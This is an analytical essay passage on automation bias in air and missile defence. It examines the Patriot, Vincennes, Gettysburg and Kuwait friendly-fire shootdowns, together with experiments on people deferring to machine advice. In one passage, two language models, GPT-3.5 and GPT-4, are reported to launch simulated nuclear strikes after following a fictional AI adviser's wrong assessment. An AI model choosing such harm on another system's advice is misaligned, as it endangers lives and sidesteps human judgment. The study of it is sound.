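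Even with better evidence, the accidents could not show which approach is safer. Three accidents cannot split more evenly than two to one between two organisations, so the count would not show a difference in safety even if both had faced the same risks. Their risks also differed. The Patriot crews were defending troops against ballistic missiles while thousands of friendly aircraft flew past, whereas the Vincennes was fighting gunboats near a civilian airport, fifteen years earlier and with different equipment. A fair comparison would require the number of friendly or civilian aircraft each service's crews had tracked and how often an operator had stopped a mistaken engagement, but Kahn and colleagues give neither figure.

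They conclude that both approaches carry risks and do not claim that either service was safer. The comparison does support their narrower point that the technology alone does not determine how much people rely on it. The Army and Navy had similar automatic modes, but their manuals, staffing and training encouraged different uses of them. The comparison does not establish whether those differences caused the accidents. That would be easier to test by giving similar crews different training and showing them the same simulated targets.

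### Changes after 2003

The Army's first advice after the war was to rely less on automation. Government Executive reported in July 2003 that a briefing from the Army's centre for lessons learned recommended operating Patriot manually and making every effort to keep batteries from working on their own. The briefing also warned that twelve years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft.

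The Air Force had already gone further by taking away Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence. A battery then needed permission from the Air Force controller for each engagement. Hawley points out that an approaching ballistic missile often leaves too little time for this, and says the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot would have had to stop, so it is unknown what harm the restriction might have done. Similar rules were still in force in 2017.

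Requiring outside permission to fire adds a real check only if the person giving it has information from another source. An Air Force controller may know where friendly aircraft are flying, but without better links between Patriot and the other air defence systems, the controller might have to rely on the battery's own report, as Admiral Less relied on the report from the Vincennes.

The Army also added a control to Patriot called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. It replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby and gave crews a separate step for deciding to fire.

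The Army tried out a Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, modeled on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. It was meant to give operators a better picture of the airspace, and to end the practice of having two people in a van run an engagement alone. More people can bring in more information, but the Vincennes had such a room, and a wrong identification spread among its crew there within about a minute. Hawley's team said the Army would have to show that the new center improved decisions and worked quickly enough.

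Training changed less. Instructors began to include situations like those of 2003 and to teach operators how to question the system's classifications, but courses did not become much longer. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong. His team also worked with the Air Defense School to test a different kind of training, in which crews practised difficult cases under expert instructors. The results were positive, and units were later able to buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley's team considered the most important part.

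### What later tests found

Hawley reported that friendly-fire shootdowns, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the first big test of the new software and coordination centre in 2006. The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required performance, so the test could not fairly show whether the new centre worked. The Army mostly ignored these problems in its request to release the software.

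Later evidence comes mainly from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E. Its 2007 entry, *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, found that the new software increased some operators' workload and demanded more expertise than Army training provided. The 2009 entry of the same name described ground tests in late 2008 in which Patriot misclassified targets, engaged some that it should not have, and failed to engage others that it should have.

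Training did not improve with the next software version. In its report for 2010, DOT&E wrote that Patriot's complexity "has exceeded the current operator capabilities and training". In 2013 DOT&E again found the training inadequate for complex engagements. This time the Army had worsened the problem by transferring many experienced operators to units that were about to deploy, so the test probably understated how well those units would have performed.

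Hawley wrote in January 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script, but he gave no numbers. In tests that ended in November 2017, Patriot successfully engaged all five of its live targets, but DOT&E reported that training was still inadequate, as it had been in the three previous operational tests. A year later, DOT&E described the training shortfalls as long-standing and reported new problems with how people and the system worked together, but the details are classified.

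DOT&E also asked for tests closer to the conditions of 2003. In 2005 it recommended trying Patriot in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft. It later asked for a flight test against an anti-radiation missile, the kind of weapon Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for. Both recommendations were still open in its 2017 report. The Army had done more to show that Patriot could hit missiles than to show that crews could recognise friendly aircraft in a crowded sky.

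There is little public evidence since 2018. In its 2025 report on the new radar for Patriot's interceptors, DOT&E said more operational testing would follow in 2026, after which it would issue a classified report. It also said that the wider American missile defence system had operated throughout the 12-day war between Iran and Israel, but left further information to a classified assessment. According to the website Legis1, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in June 2026 that staff cuts had limited DOT&E's ability to oversee tests. The public evidence therefore does not show whether the training problems have been solved or remain as serious as they were in 2017.

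### The case for automatic operation

Despite his criticism of Patriot, Hawley supports automatic operation in some circumstances. If an enemy launches many ballistic missiles at once, people approving each shot may be unable to keep up. Operators who trust the system too little can also do harm by interfering when it should operate on its own. Missing a missile may kill far more people than mistakenly shooting at an aircraft, particularly if the missile carries a chemical warhead.

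Patriot's record in 2003 supports the argument up to a point. The Defense Science Board reported that the system engaged all nine missiles threatening the areas it was defending. The Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life. But nine missiles in 30 days were not a mass attack, the situation in which full automation is most useful.

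One compromise is to let the system fire automatically at ballistic missiles while people decide whether to fire at aircraft. This works only if the system can tell the two apart. The batteries that shot down the F/A-18 were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the restriction gave the jet no protection once the system had identified a missile.

Another approach is to vary how much the system does by itself as conditions change. In his 1994 report, Hawley proposed letting operators hand tasks to the computer when they were overloaded and take them back later. He warned that switching would create work, because someone has to set up the automation and turn it on and off. A commander would also have to recognise a mass attack before letting the system fire by itself, and might have only that system's missile tracks as evidence. To a commander with no other information, the fifteen false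 missiles on Echo Battery's screen would have looked like a mass attack that called for automatic mode.

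## What experiments and error rates add to the accident reports

Investigators write accident reports when something goes wrong, so the inquiries into the Vincennes and the Patriots cannot show how often human approval works. No board investigated Alpha Battery, which apparently held its fire on a false missile, and the story is public only because a television reporter got people to talk about it. Somebody may also have caught a mistaken identification during the 150 challenges the Gulf task force issued in the month before the Vincennes fired, but there is no report on them.

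Hindsight distorts the reports that do get written. An investigator who knows that the Vincennes shot down an airliner can pick out the civilian code and the rising altitude from everything else on the consoles, so these signs seem clearer than they did at the time. Even the captain of USS Sides, who was not in a gun battle, did not conclude that the aircraft was an airliner.

An inquiry into one accident also tends to examine only one kind of mistake. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) discusses the Vincennes alongside the frigate Stark, whose captain judged an approaching jet harmless and lost part of his crew when it attacked. A rule that would have saved the airliner could have made another attack like the one on the Stark more likely to succeed, for example if it required crews to hold fire until someone had identified the aircraft.

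Experiments can fill some of these gaps. A researcher can give people the authority to refuse, make the machine's assessment wrong and put the contrary evidence on the screen, which establishes the first three of the four conditions set out earlier. The researcher then counts how many people accept the assessment anyway. Experiments are less realistic, however, because nobody's life is at risk and the participants are often not military crews.

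### The Navy's research after the Vincennes

The Stark and Vincennes incidents led the Navy to start a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. It concentrated on a warship's captain and tactical action officer.

An early study used by the programme examined 14 real incidents and identified 103 judgements that officers made about the situation. In about 87% of these, the officers matched the situation to a familiar pattern. When deciding how to act, they compared several options only about 5% of the time. An experienced officer who approves an action is therefore usually relying on recognition, and one who has recognised the wrong pattern may never consider an alternative.

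In the first main experiment, Hutchins and colleagues put six pairs of serving officers in a simulated Aegis combat information center. Each pair worked through four scenarios of about 25 minutes each, with 11 to 14 aircraft or ships that needed attention and many more in the background. The researchers recorded everything the officers said and did, then counted the errors that could have caused deaths or serious political embarrassment.

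The mean was 14 such errors, with counts from 9 to 22. On average the officers took only half of the actions the rules of engagement required. Most of the errors were omissions, such as failing to warn an aircraft or failing to defend the ship against one that had come within range.

The researchers recorded only two improper engagements in the whole experiment, both of Mirage F-1 fighters. They counted these as errors because the officers had skipped a step, such as identifying or warning the aircraft; the jets were not necessarily the wrong targets. Overloaded officers mostly erred by doing too little, as on the Stark, rather than by firing wrongly, as on the Vincennes. The choice of operating mode therefore matters, because inaction prevents a launch only in semi-automatic mode.

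In the baseline tests, officers also made several mistakes that investigators and critics had debated in the Vincennes case. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes officers who confused track numbers, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, or kept their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later. The tests can't establish which of these mistakes happened on the Vincennes, but experienced officers made all three in a laboratory, so the crew need not have been unusually bad or frightened to make them.

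In the experiment, unlike on the real ship, Navy personnel working for the researchers played the identification supervisor and the tactical information coordinator, the two posts where the Vincennes errors began. So the experiment could show how commanders handled information, but not how a false report starts among their subordinates.

### New displays and training

The researchers then built displays that reduced how much officers had to remember. One plotted an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship and replayed its path so far, with an arrow showing whether it was climbing or descending. According to Hutchins and colleagues, officers generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as more of a threat, but find heights in between hard to interpret. Flight 655 was at about 13,000 feet when the Vincennes fired, so knowing whether it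 was climbing or descending was more useful than knowing its altitude.

Another display showed the computer's judgement of whether the aircraft was a threat, along with the evidence for and against that judgement and the assumptions an officer would have to accept to agree with it. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that officers who had tried earlier versions wanted the raw data before deciding to fire. The display was an attempt to prevent nominal control by giving the person approving the shot grounds to disagree with the computer.

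Morrison and colleagues tested an early version with eight expert teams. Each team ran two scenarios with the new displays and two without, in varying order, for 32 runs altogether.

| Measure | Effect of the new displays |
|---|---|
| Naming the most important contacts, early and midway | Better |
| Naming them late in the scenario | No clear difference |
| Timely defence against imminent threats | Better |
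| Warning aircraft or pointing fire-control radar at them | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Fewer |
| Requests to clarify speed or altitude | Less common |

The last two results are the most relevant to the Vincennes, where the captain learned the aircraft's altitude from spoken reports. Officers who could see an aircraft's behaviour for themselves depended less on such reports.

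The experiment did not establish that the displays would prevent a mistaken shootdown. Faster defensive action is an improvement only when the threat is real, and the published measures do not include how often teams fired at neutral or friendly aircraft. The claim that the displays would reduce such mistakes rests on the officers' own ratings and the designers' reasoning. The researchers also did not report a trial in which the computer's threat assessment was wrong, so nobody knows whether the list of contrary evidence would have led officers to reject a wrong assessment.

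The programme also worked on training. In *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, McCarthy, Johnston and Paris report that several methods improved the performance of individuals and teams. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith set out plans to study training and displays together. The reported improvements are encouraging evidence that crews can get better at air defence under pressure, but crews could improve at the whole task without getting better at catching a machine's mistakes.

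### An AI warning of a nuclear attack

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises an undergraduate thesis that offers a more direct test. In the first study, 113 participants each read five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. Every crisis came with 25 warning indicators, such as an abrupt near-silence in North Korean communications. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of an attack and decide whether to launch a nuclear strike first.

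Tao divided the participants into three groups. The control group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw risk assessments that they believed came from an AI system trained on military data, but that Tao had written to suit the experiment. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had attacked. For one of these two groups, the assessments roughly matched all four outcomes. For the other, one assessment gave an absurdly high risk in a quiet situation.

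In the fifth crisis the indicators did not look dangerous, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a strike.

| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

This fits the four conditions better than any of the three shootdowns does, because the participants had the contrary data in front of them. Those with the reliable AI also raised their own estimates of the risk, so evidently many of them trusted its number over the data they could read. In Tao's analysis, people tended to launch once they thought an attack was about 61% likely, so anyone who adopted the AI's estimate of 67% was past that threshold.

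The groups were small, however. If all 113 people answered, the percentages correspond to 3 launches among 34 people, 11 among 35 and 4 among 44. The first two groups differ by about 23 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 5 to 41. About two-thirds of the people with the reliable AI still refused to launch, so the check worked for them, but a safeguard that fails in nearly a third of cases would be alarming in nuclear warning.

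It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the adviser being a machine. Tao had no group that received the same advice from a human expert, and acknowledges that people might have followed a human just as readily. Lustig's trust in his shipmates on the Vincennes also suggests that this is possible.

The group that had seen the AI fail launched about as rarely as the group that had no AI. Tao concludes that practice with a failing system could protect operators against automation bias. That is plausible, and Echo Battery's officers reportedly reacted the same way after the F/A-18 was lost. But the fifth crisis contained only a false warning, so the experiment could not show whether these participants had learned to check the AI or merely to ignore it, which would lead them to dismiss a real warning too.

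Adding a second AI to check the first would not clearly help. Tao gave the same crises to two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Without AI advice, neither model launched in any of its ten runs. With the reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten and GPT-4 in four.

### How far volunteers resemble crews

Of Tao's participants, 68% reported no significant relevant expertise, and only 9% had a military affiliation. Officers might take more care when the stakes are real, and leaders may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. Tao also gives reasons to expect more deference in a real crisis: greater stress, thousands of indicators instead of 25, and months or years of good experience with the system instead of four rounds.

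*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young, university-educated civilians in several countries who had done the same task three years earlier. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then offered an identification, and participants could change their answer.

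In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the rates estimated with the study's statistical model are about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than chance. The model adjusts for this difference, but a civilian who was guessing had little reason to reject the AI's advice.

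The study also compares AI advice with human advice, which Tao's did not. Cadets changed their answers about equally often for the AI and for the human analyst. Testing made more difference, as cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it had not. They seem to have been weighing evidence about the adviser more than blindly trusting machines.

It is also doubtful that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, as reported. The researchers counted advice as followed only if a person changed their answer to match it. Their calculation seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the person's first answer, since the number of rounds is about what one would expect in that case. A person who answered correctly and then received the same answer from the AI would apparently count as having rejected its advice.

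Studies in other fields also suggest that experiments on amateurs overstate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers three experiments that found much weaker bias among experts doing realistic work, and four that found none among experts doing suitable tasks. Five of the studies that did find the bias used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the AI's answers carefully.

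Tao's 31% is probably a poor estimate for trained officers, and may well be too high. But the West Point cadets also differed from Patriot crews. They were volunteers in an international relations course, and nobody had drilled them to trust the system without question. Kahn and colleagues concede in their West Point study that standing procedures could make people rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, whatever their personal inclinations. The Army's inquiries found roughly this kind of overreliance in Patriot units.

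### One flight in 20,500, or two engagements in eleven

Experiments measure how people respond to a wrong assessment, but not how often they will meet one. The Defense Science Board's figures of 41,000 coalition sorties and nine missile engagements, together with the two friendly jets Patriot shot down, allow a rough estimate of that frequency.

The error rate was only two in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500, but it was two in eleven engagements, or 18%, which Hawley called unacceptable. The per-flight rate measures the danger to pilots of flying past the batteries. A crew deciding whether to believe a missile symbol on its screen needs the per-engagement rate.

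The gap arises because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles, so even a very rare error produced a noticeable share of the alarms. Suppose the system detects all nine real missiles and wrongly reports a missile in some fraction *f* of friendly sorties. The share of alarms that are real is then

9 ÷ (9 + 41,000 × *f*)

| False alarms per sortie | False missiles | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are real |
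|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |

In the last row the system handles 99.9% of friendly flights correctly, yet more than four alarms in five are false. The share of false alarms depends just as much on how many missiles the enemy fires. At the first row's error rate, 98% of alarms would have been real if the enemy had fired 100 missiles. If it had fired none, every alarm would have been false, however good the system.

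Nine of the eleven engagements were against missiles and two were against jets, so a crew that approved every engagement without looking would have been right nine times. Refusing every engagement would have saved both jets but let all nine missiles through, and refusing half at random would on average have saved one jet and let through four or five missiles. Human approval improves on the machine's decisions only if operators can tell false alarms from real threats, and the operators who shot down the Tornado had almost no means of doing so.

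At these odds, crews that trusted the system would usually have been right. With up to 40 American fire units in the theatre and only eleven engagements, most units probably never fired, and those that did usually hit a real missile. Few crews would have seen the system fail for themselves, which is what made Tao's participants cautious. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues in the West Point study, similarly found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. If one sortie in 1,000 had caused a false alarm, crews would have seen dozens of false missiles within a month and would soon have stopped believing the screen, perhaps even when a missile was real.

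The calculation counts only the two wrong engagements as false alarms, although crews or their advisers reportedly stopped others. Adding the track that Alpha refused and the fifteen missiles on Echo's screen would make 18 false alarms and nine real ones, so only a third of the alarms would have been real. Those accounts come from unnamed sources, and the fifteen tracks may not represent fifteen separate flights. But if the accounts are even roughly right, the system raised many more false alarms than the two that led to shootdowns, and people caught most of them.

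Errors from before the war are missing too. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 exercise and had further simulated engagements of friendly forces in April 2002. The count of nine real missiles covers only those that Patriot engaged. According to *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), the Army's report documented 23 Iraqi launches, although one missile blew itself up and many others did not threaten a defended area.

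A sortie is also a crude measure of exposure, because some flights never came near a battery while others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that 60 fire units could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, which would put the error rate at around one in a million observations. Two accidents are too few to fix any rate precisely. If they were independent chance events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 170,000 sorties to one in 6,000.

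The eleven engagements involved two kinds of alarm. The F/A-18 was displayed as a ballistic missile, and nine of the ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles were correct. The Tornado was displayed as an anti-radiation missile, and none of the eleven engagements was against a real one. Patriot's record of recognising ballistic missiles was therefore not a good reason for an operator to trust the Tornado's symbol.

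## The friendly-fire shootdowns of 2024 and 2026

The 2003 error rates come from a single month, and both equipment and training have changed since. USS Gettysburg was the most advanced cruiser of its class and had upgraded air defences when it shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea in December 2024, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. Fourteen months later, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es.

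Far more is known about the 2024 case. The Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page investigation in December 2025, and reporters have quoted its main findings. As of early December 2026, US Central Command does not appear to have published any findings on the F-15Es.

### How the Gettysburg came to fire

The Gettysburg was escorting the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, whose strike group had come to the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, an Iranian-backed Yemeni movement that was attacking ships. On 21 December the carrier's jets struck Houthi positions for the first time. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

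The Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence but had no part in planning the strike. Members of its combat information center team did not know when the jets would leave or how they would return, according to the report as quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. The Navy had also cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days because it had too few refuelling ships.

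After the Houthi response, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised and called his superiors to voice concern, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). As the jets later returned to the carrier, the cruiser had several problems at once:

- The watch had just changed, and the new operators did not know that the ship's IFF was malfunctioning, as The Washington Times (2025) reported.
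- The ship's helicopter was landing, so the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the engagements.
- The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was faulty.
- Link 16, the network over which American ships and aircraft share positions and identities, had been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening.

Observers on the Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft had landed, but two Super Hornets, a newer model of the F/A-18, were still in the air. They appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the team mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

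Hodges decided to fire, and between 23:25 and 23:26 Greenwich time the cruiser launched one missile at each jet. The first crew had watched the launch and assumed that the target was a drone, until the missile turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit. The second crew switched on their afterburners to outrun the other missile, which passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

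Accounts of the second missile differ. AP reported that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, while The Washington Times reported that it deactivated. The jet's crew saw the missile's motor burn out before it passed them, but that doesn't establish whether anyone on the ship intervened. If someone did, they stopped the missile at the last opportunity, after launch, and perhaps saved two lives.

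### What the ship's systems got wrong

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' description of an IFF system that failed intermittently. The system showed out-of-date replies, failed to display replies in Mode 5 (the newer encrypted mode), and did not match its data with the network ships use to share radar tracks. Crew members had not properly reported these failures up the chain of command. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, but its own account includes the IFF malfunction.

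A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue." The Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system that both the Gettysburg and the Vincennes used.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed but unofficial explanation in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an essay that appeared months before the Navy released its report. He wrote that the ship automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any missile launch, and that the system will not let the crew fire at an aircraft that answers correctly. This automatic check on a human decision failed, by Eyer's account, because Aegis software sometimes delayed Mode 5 replies, Link 16 identities, and reports from the operators who analyse radar emissions. He wrote that the Navy had delivered the software with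 faults it did not disclose to the ship.

Eyer also believed that several people had correctly identified the jet. One operator got a valid Mode 5 reply before the helicopter landing, but the ship then lost the track and someone labelled it a missile when it reappeared. Another recognised the jet's radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to be heard.

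The official findings support Eyer on the IFF and Link 16 faults. The published excerpts do not confirm his stories about individual operators, which he attributes only to people who knew parts of the case. He also calls the shootdown "inevitable", although by his own account any of these operators could have prevented it by speaking up.

### Who could have stopped it

The investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". They wrote that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team was unable to help him regain it. They also blamed others in the strike group. According to the passage quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not speak up, though the Navy had trained them to.

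The investigators also found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the cruiser from firing at the second jet. At 23:25 the group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The officer on watch for the admiral took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire.

That delay probably did not cause the second launch, because the cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. To prevent the second launch, the admiral would have had to recognise the first mistake, be sure of it and get an order to the Gettysburg in that time. Hawley thought an Army board was guilty of hindsight when it expected something similar of the Patriot tactical director in 2003. The delay mattered more for the third aircraft, which was still at risk.

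### Trust in a missing reply

The captain had the authority to refuse, so the first of the four conditions holds. Nothing in the published findings suggests that an automatic mode fired the missiles.

The second condition, that the machine's assessment was wrong, holds only in part. The Patriot displays of 2003 showed a missile that did not exist. According to published accounts, the Gettysburg's system failed to mark two jets as friendly, and the crew then concluded that the jets were missiles. The investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. An operator who thinks IFF works will read a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft is not friendly. The crew relied too heavily on the system, but it misled them by leaving out information.

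Whether the error was detectable depends on whose information counts. The Washington Times quotes a reference to "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. People on the carrier had some of the information, and under the strict test used here, it was not available to Hodges unless someone told him. But the investigators also judged his decision wrong given the information available to him. The published excerpts do not list that information, so it is hard to tell how much of it he had seen.

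Official findings give some support to the last condition, that the crew accepted the assessment without weighing it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. AP drew the same conclusion about the combat information center. Neither account shows what Hodges himself considered before firing.

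The Gettysburg shootdown is closer to automation bias than the Vincennes or either of the 2003 Patriot cases, because investigators concluded that the strike group had both the information and the time to discover the mistake. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no way of discovering theirs. But the investigators also emphasized poor planning and how little the group had practiced together. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor integration and weak backup as causes and does not mention automation.

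### The F-15Es over Kuwait

The three F-15Es went down at 23:03 US Eastern time on 1 March 2026 (07:03 on 2 March in Kuwait). All six aircrew ejected safely. CENTCOM said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

People first assumed that surface-to-air missiles were responsible, according to The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot*. Kuwait has Patriot batteries, so another Patriot shootdown like those of 2003 seemed possible. But on 4 March the Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three F-15Es with three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. TWZ could not independently confirm the story,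 according to its article *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*.

A video that circulated online seems to show the Kuwaiti jet attacking from close enough for its pilot to see the target. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) cautioned that nobody had authenticated it. In December, AP still attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could include fighters as well as ground batteries.

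If a pilot fired, the case is not evidence about automated classification. He presumably could have held fire, but there is no known machine assessment for him to accept or reject, so the other three conditions cannot be applied. If the video is genuine, the case would show that someone close enough to see an aircraft can still misidentify it. If a ground battery fired instead, the case might resemble the Patriot shootdowns, but investigators would first have to establish what the battery's display showed.

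It is also unclear whether the F-15Es were transmitting IFF signals. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that an F-15E would be hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft, and that a silent transponder would not justify an attack without some sign of hostile intent.

No published investigation supports the headline of New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, and the article itself says the cause may not be known soon. The Gettysburg findings concern faulty IFF, data links and Aegis software, not AI.

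An American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and the F-16's pilot ejected. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes Central Command's preliminary explanation, "incorrect targeting". Until investigators explain how the attacking crew chose its target, this case cannot show anything about automation either.

### Old causes and new ones

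| | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 | Gettysburg, 2024 | Kuwait, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Gun battle with speedboats | Watching for ballistic missiles | Hours of air defence, then a watch change and a helicopter landing | Unknown; drones were entering the airspace |
| Reason to expect an attack | Intelligence warnings and an Iranian F-14 deployment | Iraqi missile launches | Real missiles and drones that night | An Iranian drone had killed six US soldiers the day before |
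| Time to decide | About 3 minutes 40 seconds from the captain first learning of a possible threat, according to Fogarty | About a minute for the Tornado; probably less for the F/A-18 | No published figure, but enough according to investigators | Unknown |
| Shared information | No usable live data link to the task force commander | One battery nearly isolated; others shared the same error | Faulty IFF and Link 16; air-defence plan not sent to all units | Unknown |

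Every crew had good reason to expect an attack. The Gettysburg's crew had the strongest reason, because its strike group had destroyed cruise missiles that same night. An ambiguous track is more likely to be a threat in such conditions, but a crew that expects an attack is also more likely to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat.

A missing IFF reply misled crews in both 2003 and 2024. In 2003 the Tornado's own transponder had failed, while the known IFF fault in 2024 was on the ship sending the query. A fault on the ship is arguably worse, because the crew may fail to recognise many friendly aircraft, not just one. In both cases, the operators did not know about faults that people elsewhere knew about. Patriot units did not pass on their experience of false missile tracks, and the new watch on the Gettysburg did not know that the ship's IFF was unreliable.

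If Eyer is right, people on the Gettysburg, as on the Vincennes, identified the aircraft correctly but had no effect on the captain's decision. This time, however, the computer apparently failed to deliver one of the reports. Telling crews to speak up would help with that failure only if they knew the report had not arrived.

The software faults are also new, at least in this form. The Vincennes had accurate data that its displays made hard to use, whereas the Gettysburg's systems sometimes failed to show the crew which aircraft were friendly. After 2003, the Defense Science Board asked for better IFF and a shared picture of the airspace. The Navy had newer equipment for both by 2024, but it did not work reliably when the crew needed it.

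Modern ships may still make this mistake less often. By Air Force Times' count, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and Business Insider called the Gettysburg shootdown the most serious friendly-fire incident of the campaign. In February 2024 a German warship also fired on an American Reaper drone by mistake, but a technical fault stopped its missiles from reaching the drone. The count of 200 covers attempted attacks rather than engagements, so it does not give an error rate comparable with Patriot's two in eleven.

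An average over the whole campaign would also greatly understate the risk of approving a launch on a bad night. On the night of the shootdown, when the equipment faults, the watch change and the Houthi attack coincided, the strike group destroyed four real threats and fired at two friendly jets, so a third of those six targets were its own aircraft.

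## How people handled false alarms in missile warning

Staff who watch for nuclear attack have dealt with false alarms for more than sixty years. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, but people quickly recognized the error, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. As far as anyone knows, no country has launched a nuclear weapon because of a false alarm. This record is the main evidence against the view that people accept whatever a warning system reports.

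### From the sensors to the president

By 1979 the United States used satellites to detect the heat of a missile's rocket motor and ground radars to track the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), calls this pairing a critical cross-check, because something that looks like a rocket's heat to a satellite will rarely also look like a missile on radar.

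The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), in Colorado, analysed the data and sent its conclusions to the Pentagon, a backup command post and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers. All three also received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars, so their duty officers could compare NORAD's conclusions with the original detections.

If something looked wrong, the four posts held a conference call. There were three levels:

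- A **Missile Display Conference** brought in the duty officers. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 147 to examine possible threats to North America, almost two a week, and 3,703 routine ones.
- A **Threat Assessment Conference** brought in senior commanders and started precautions to protect the forces. There were four in 1979 and 1980.
- A **Missile Attack Conference** would have brought in the president. Nobody had ever called one.

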